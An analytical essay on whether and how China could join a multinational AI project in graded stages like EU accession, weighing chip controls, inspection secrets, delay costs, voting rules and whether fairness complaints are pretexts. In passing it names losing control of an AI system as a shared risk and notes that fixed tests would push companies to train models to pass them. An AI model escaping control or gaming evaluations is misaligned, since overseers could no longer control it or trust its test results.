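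American policy is making the outside option worse, at least for now. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad to access chips they couldn't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

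In the model, a rule that reduced China's outside option from 60 to 50 would make three stages acceptable without any change in the terms. The founders could be tempted to rely on pressure and leave the unfair clauses as they are. But the pressure may wear off. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported that American-led restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. If Chinese chips catch up in five years, the outside option could rise above 60, and China, having joined under pressure, might then leave.

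Founding the project would itself weaken China's position. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, other countries might force a single leading country to share its model weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and could contain the whole chip supply chain. This would make the project safer for its members, but it would also give China a reason to oppose it before it began.

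### Why the timing differs from EU accession

EU accession takes many years, but the single market will be much the same whether Montenegro joins in 2028 or 2030. AI changes faster. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. If China spent ten years reaching full membership of a joint AI project, the existing members might have made all the important decisions before it could vote.

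Delay therefore reduces the value of final rights. Suppose that each stage takes six months and that full membership loses a tenth of its value during each stage because the members make decisions they can't reverse. After three stages, it is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73. Joining is then worth at most 53, so the peer with an outside option of 60 refuses even if it is certain to get in. A slow process can do as much harm as a restricted vote, even if the formal rules treat the applicant equally.

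Shorter stages would reduce the loss, but they would give the founders less evidence. The EU wants to see years of independent court decisions before it trusts a candidate's judges. Inspectors can count chips or check a data centre's electricity use within weeks, but it takes much longer to learn whether a government will keep its promises when breaking them becomes profitable. The founders could set short stages for things they can measure and continue inspecting everyone after entry.

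China would also have reason to doubt the founders' promises. Suppose they agree in 2027 to admit China in 2029. If their AI improves quickly in between, they will need China's cooperation less by then and have less reason to honour the deal. EU members have broken their word to candidates too, but North Macedonia could resume its talks where they stopped. A country that had paused its own AI programme for two years might never catch up.

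### Secrets lost before benefits arrive

When the EU screens a candidate's laws, the Commission learns details such as how the country licenses slaughterhouses. The candidate loses little by revealing this, even if it never joins. Inspectors of an AI programme could learn where the data centres are, how many chips they hold, who supplied those chips and perhaps how engineers train the models. Military planners, hackers and export-control officials could use this information, and the inspected country couldn't take it back. In 1946, the Soviet Union had a similar reason to worry about revealing its uranium.

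This affects what China would have left if it failed a later stage. The table above assumes that its own programme would then be worth nothing, which is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that China could still recover 40 of the 60 it started with. Joining would then be worth

10 + 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) − 30 = 20 + 60*p*,

and China would accept if *p* were at least 0.67. Three stages at 90% each would be good enough. But if inspection revealed so much that the programme would be worth only 20 after a failed entry, the lowest acceptable *p* would rise to 0.75, and China would refuse the same three stages.

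The founders could therefore make graded entry more attractive by letting China keep more of its own programme until full entry. That would be seriously risky for them, because a rival that could easily return to competing might join just long enough to collect the early benefits. They could instead postpone the most revealing inspections. Chip counts could come before entry to the buildings, and nobody would need to see training methods until both sides had something to lose by leaving.

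### Fairer terms and what they would cost the founders

The most direct answer to the complaint about having to follow others' rules is to write the safety rules together. In the model, this could remove much of the status loss, which would lower the peer's threshold from 0.8 towards 0.7. It would also let China object to something like the ban on open weights before the founders had committed to it. However, the talks could take a long time while both sides' companies kept building more powerful systems, and China might agree only to weak rules. Negotiators would also have to discuss how they test for dangerous abilities, which could reveal those abilities to a rival.

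The founders could limit these drawbacks by negotiating a small core of entry conditions with China and writing the rest themselves. The core would cover risks that threaten everyone, such as losing control of an AI system. Lu notes that a dialogue on AI between the two governments is still taking shape, which might be a place to start. Both sides would need to define their terms precisely. If one took "control" to mean that engineers can shut a system down, and the other took it to mean that the system does not criticise the government, they could sign the same sentence and disagree about whether anyone had obeyed it.

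Fixed criteria would protect China against new demands, but a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to train models to pass those tests. A better guarantee would fix the procedure for changing the tests. New tests would need evidence of a new risk, several months' notice and a vote. They would apply to every member's models at once, so the founders could not invent a test for China alone.

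The United States would find it harder than most other founders to give up the single-state veto. It would probably supply most of the chips and models, and Congress might refuse to pay for a project that could give them to China against American wishes. Even without that veto, the United States could use its 52% of the votes to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The project could instead have independent inspectors decide whether China had passed a stage, and let the members overrule them only by a large majority that no single founder could assemble or block. The United States could keep a veto over the release of weights, where a mistake would do the most damage.

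Reciprocal inspection would answer the charge of a double standard better than anything else. Chinese officials, or neutral inspectors whom both sides trusted, would check American data centres while American inspectors checked Chinese ones. But the side that is ahead has more to lose from a leak, and China's engineers are close enough to the frontier to use almost anything they learn. The founders would want to restrict both sides' inspectors to facts such as the number of chips and the scale of training runs. Those facts might be enough to enforce a limit on training, but they couldn't show what a model could do.

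The founders' best argument for tiers is that a leak can't be undone. If Montenegro backslides after joining the EU, the other members can freeze its funds and may soon be able to suspend its vote too. If a member of an AI project copies the weights of a dangerous model, suspending that member will not remove its copy. Even partners can be a risk. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop a multinational project's technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related case for keeping tiers in chip exports, arguing that large-scale smuggling to China would continue if the United States mostly lifted its controls on other countries. It also warns that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets.

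But the argument about leaks doesn't justify restricting votes, because a country can vote on safety rules without seeing a model's weights. The founders could therefore reverse the EU's order, in which candidates get money and market access first and a vote last. China would vote on the common safety rules from the first stage and receive sensitive technology only at the last. This would reduce its loss of status early on, when it was giving up the most. China might use its votes to delay or weaken the rules, but that risk is more tolerable if no single member has a veto.

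### Whether the complaint would be a pretext

China's government might complain about fairness when it was really refusing because it expected to win on its own. Its principles also suit its interests. Chinese companies give their models away, so China benefits when everyone praises openness, and it has an obvious reason to oppose export controls because it can't buy the best chips. Its commitment to openness could weaken as its models improve. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models.

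Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, doubts that China would put equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model with its government's data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology. She finds it hard to imagine China supporting this, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

None of this proves that the complaint would be insincere, because people often believe principles that also benefit them. China's officials would also have good reason for distrust if the founders kept a majority of the votes and could add tests at will. The founders could learn more by fixing the clause that China objected to and seeing what it did next. If China raised a new objection after each fix, they would have more reason to suspect a pretext, though a government can also have several honest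 objections to a bad offer. The easier concessions, such as applying every test to the founders' own models, would be worth making even if they revealed nothing about China's motives.

Other governments would also be watching. Costigan points out that Xi's speech was aimed more at the many countries without leading AI companies than at policymakers in Washington. Indonesia and Kenya have both signed the WAICO agreement, and the founders of a joint AI project would probably want them to follow the project's rules too. If China refused an offer that gave it a vote and the same tests as everyone else, those governments would have less reason to believe that the founders had set out to exclude it.
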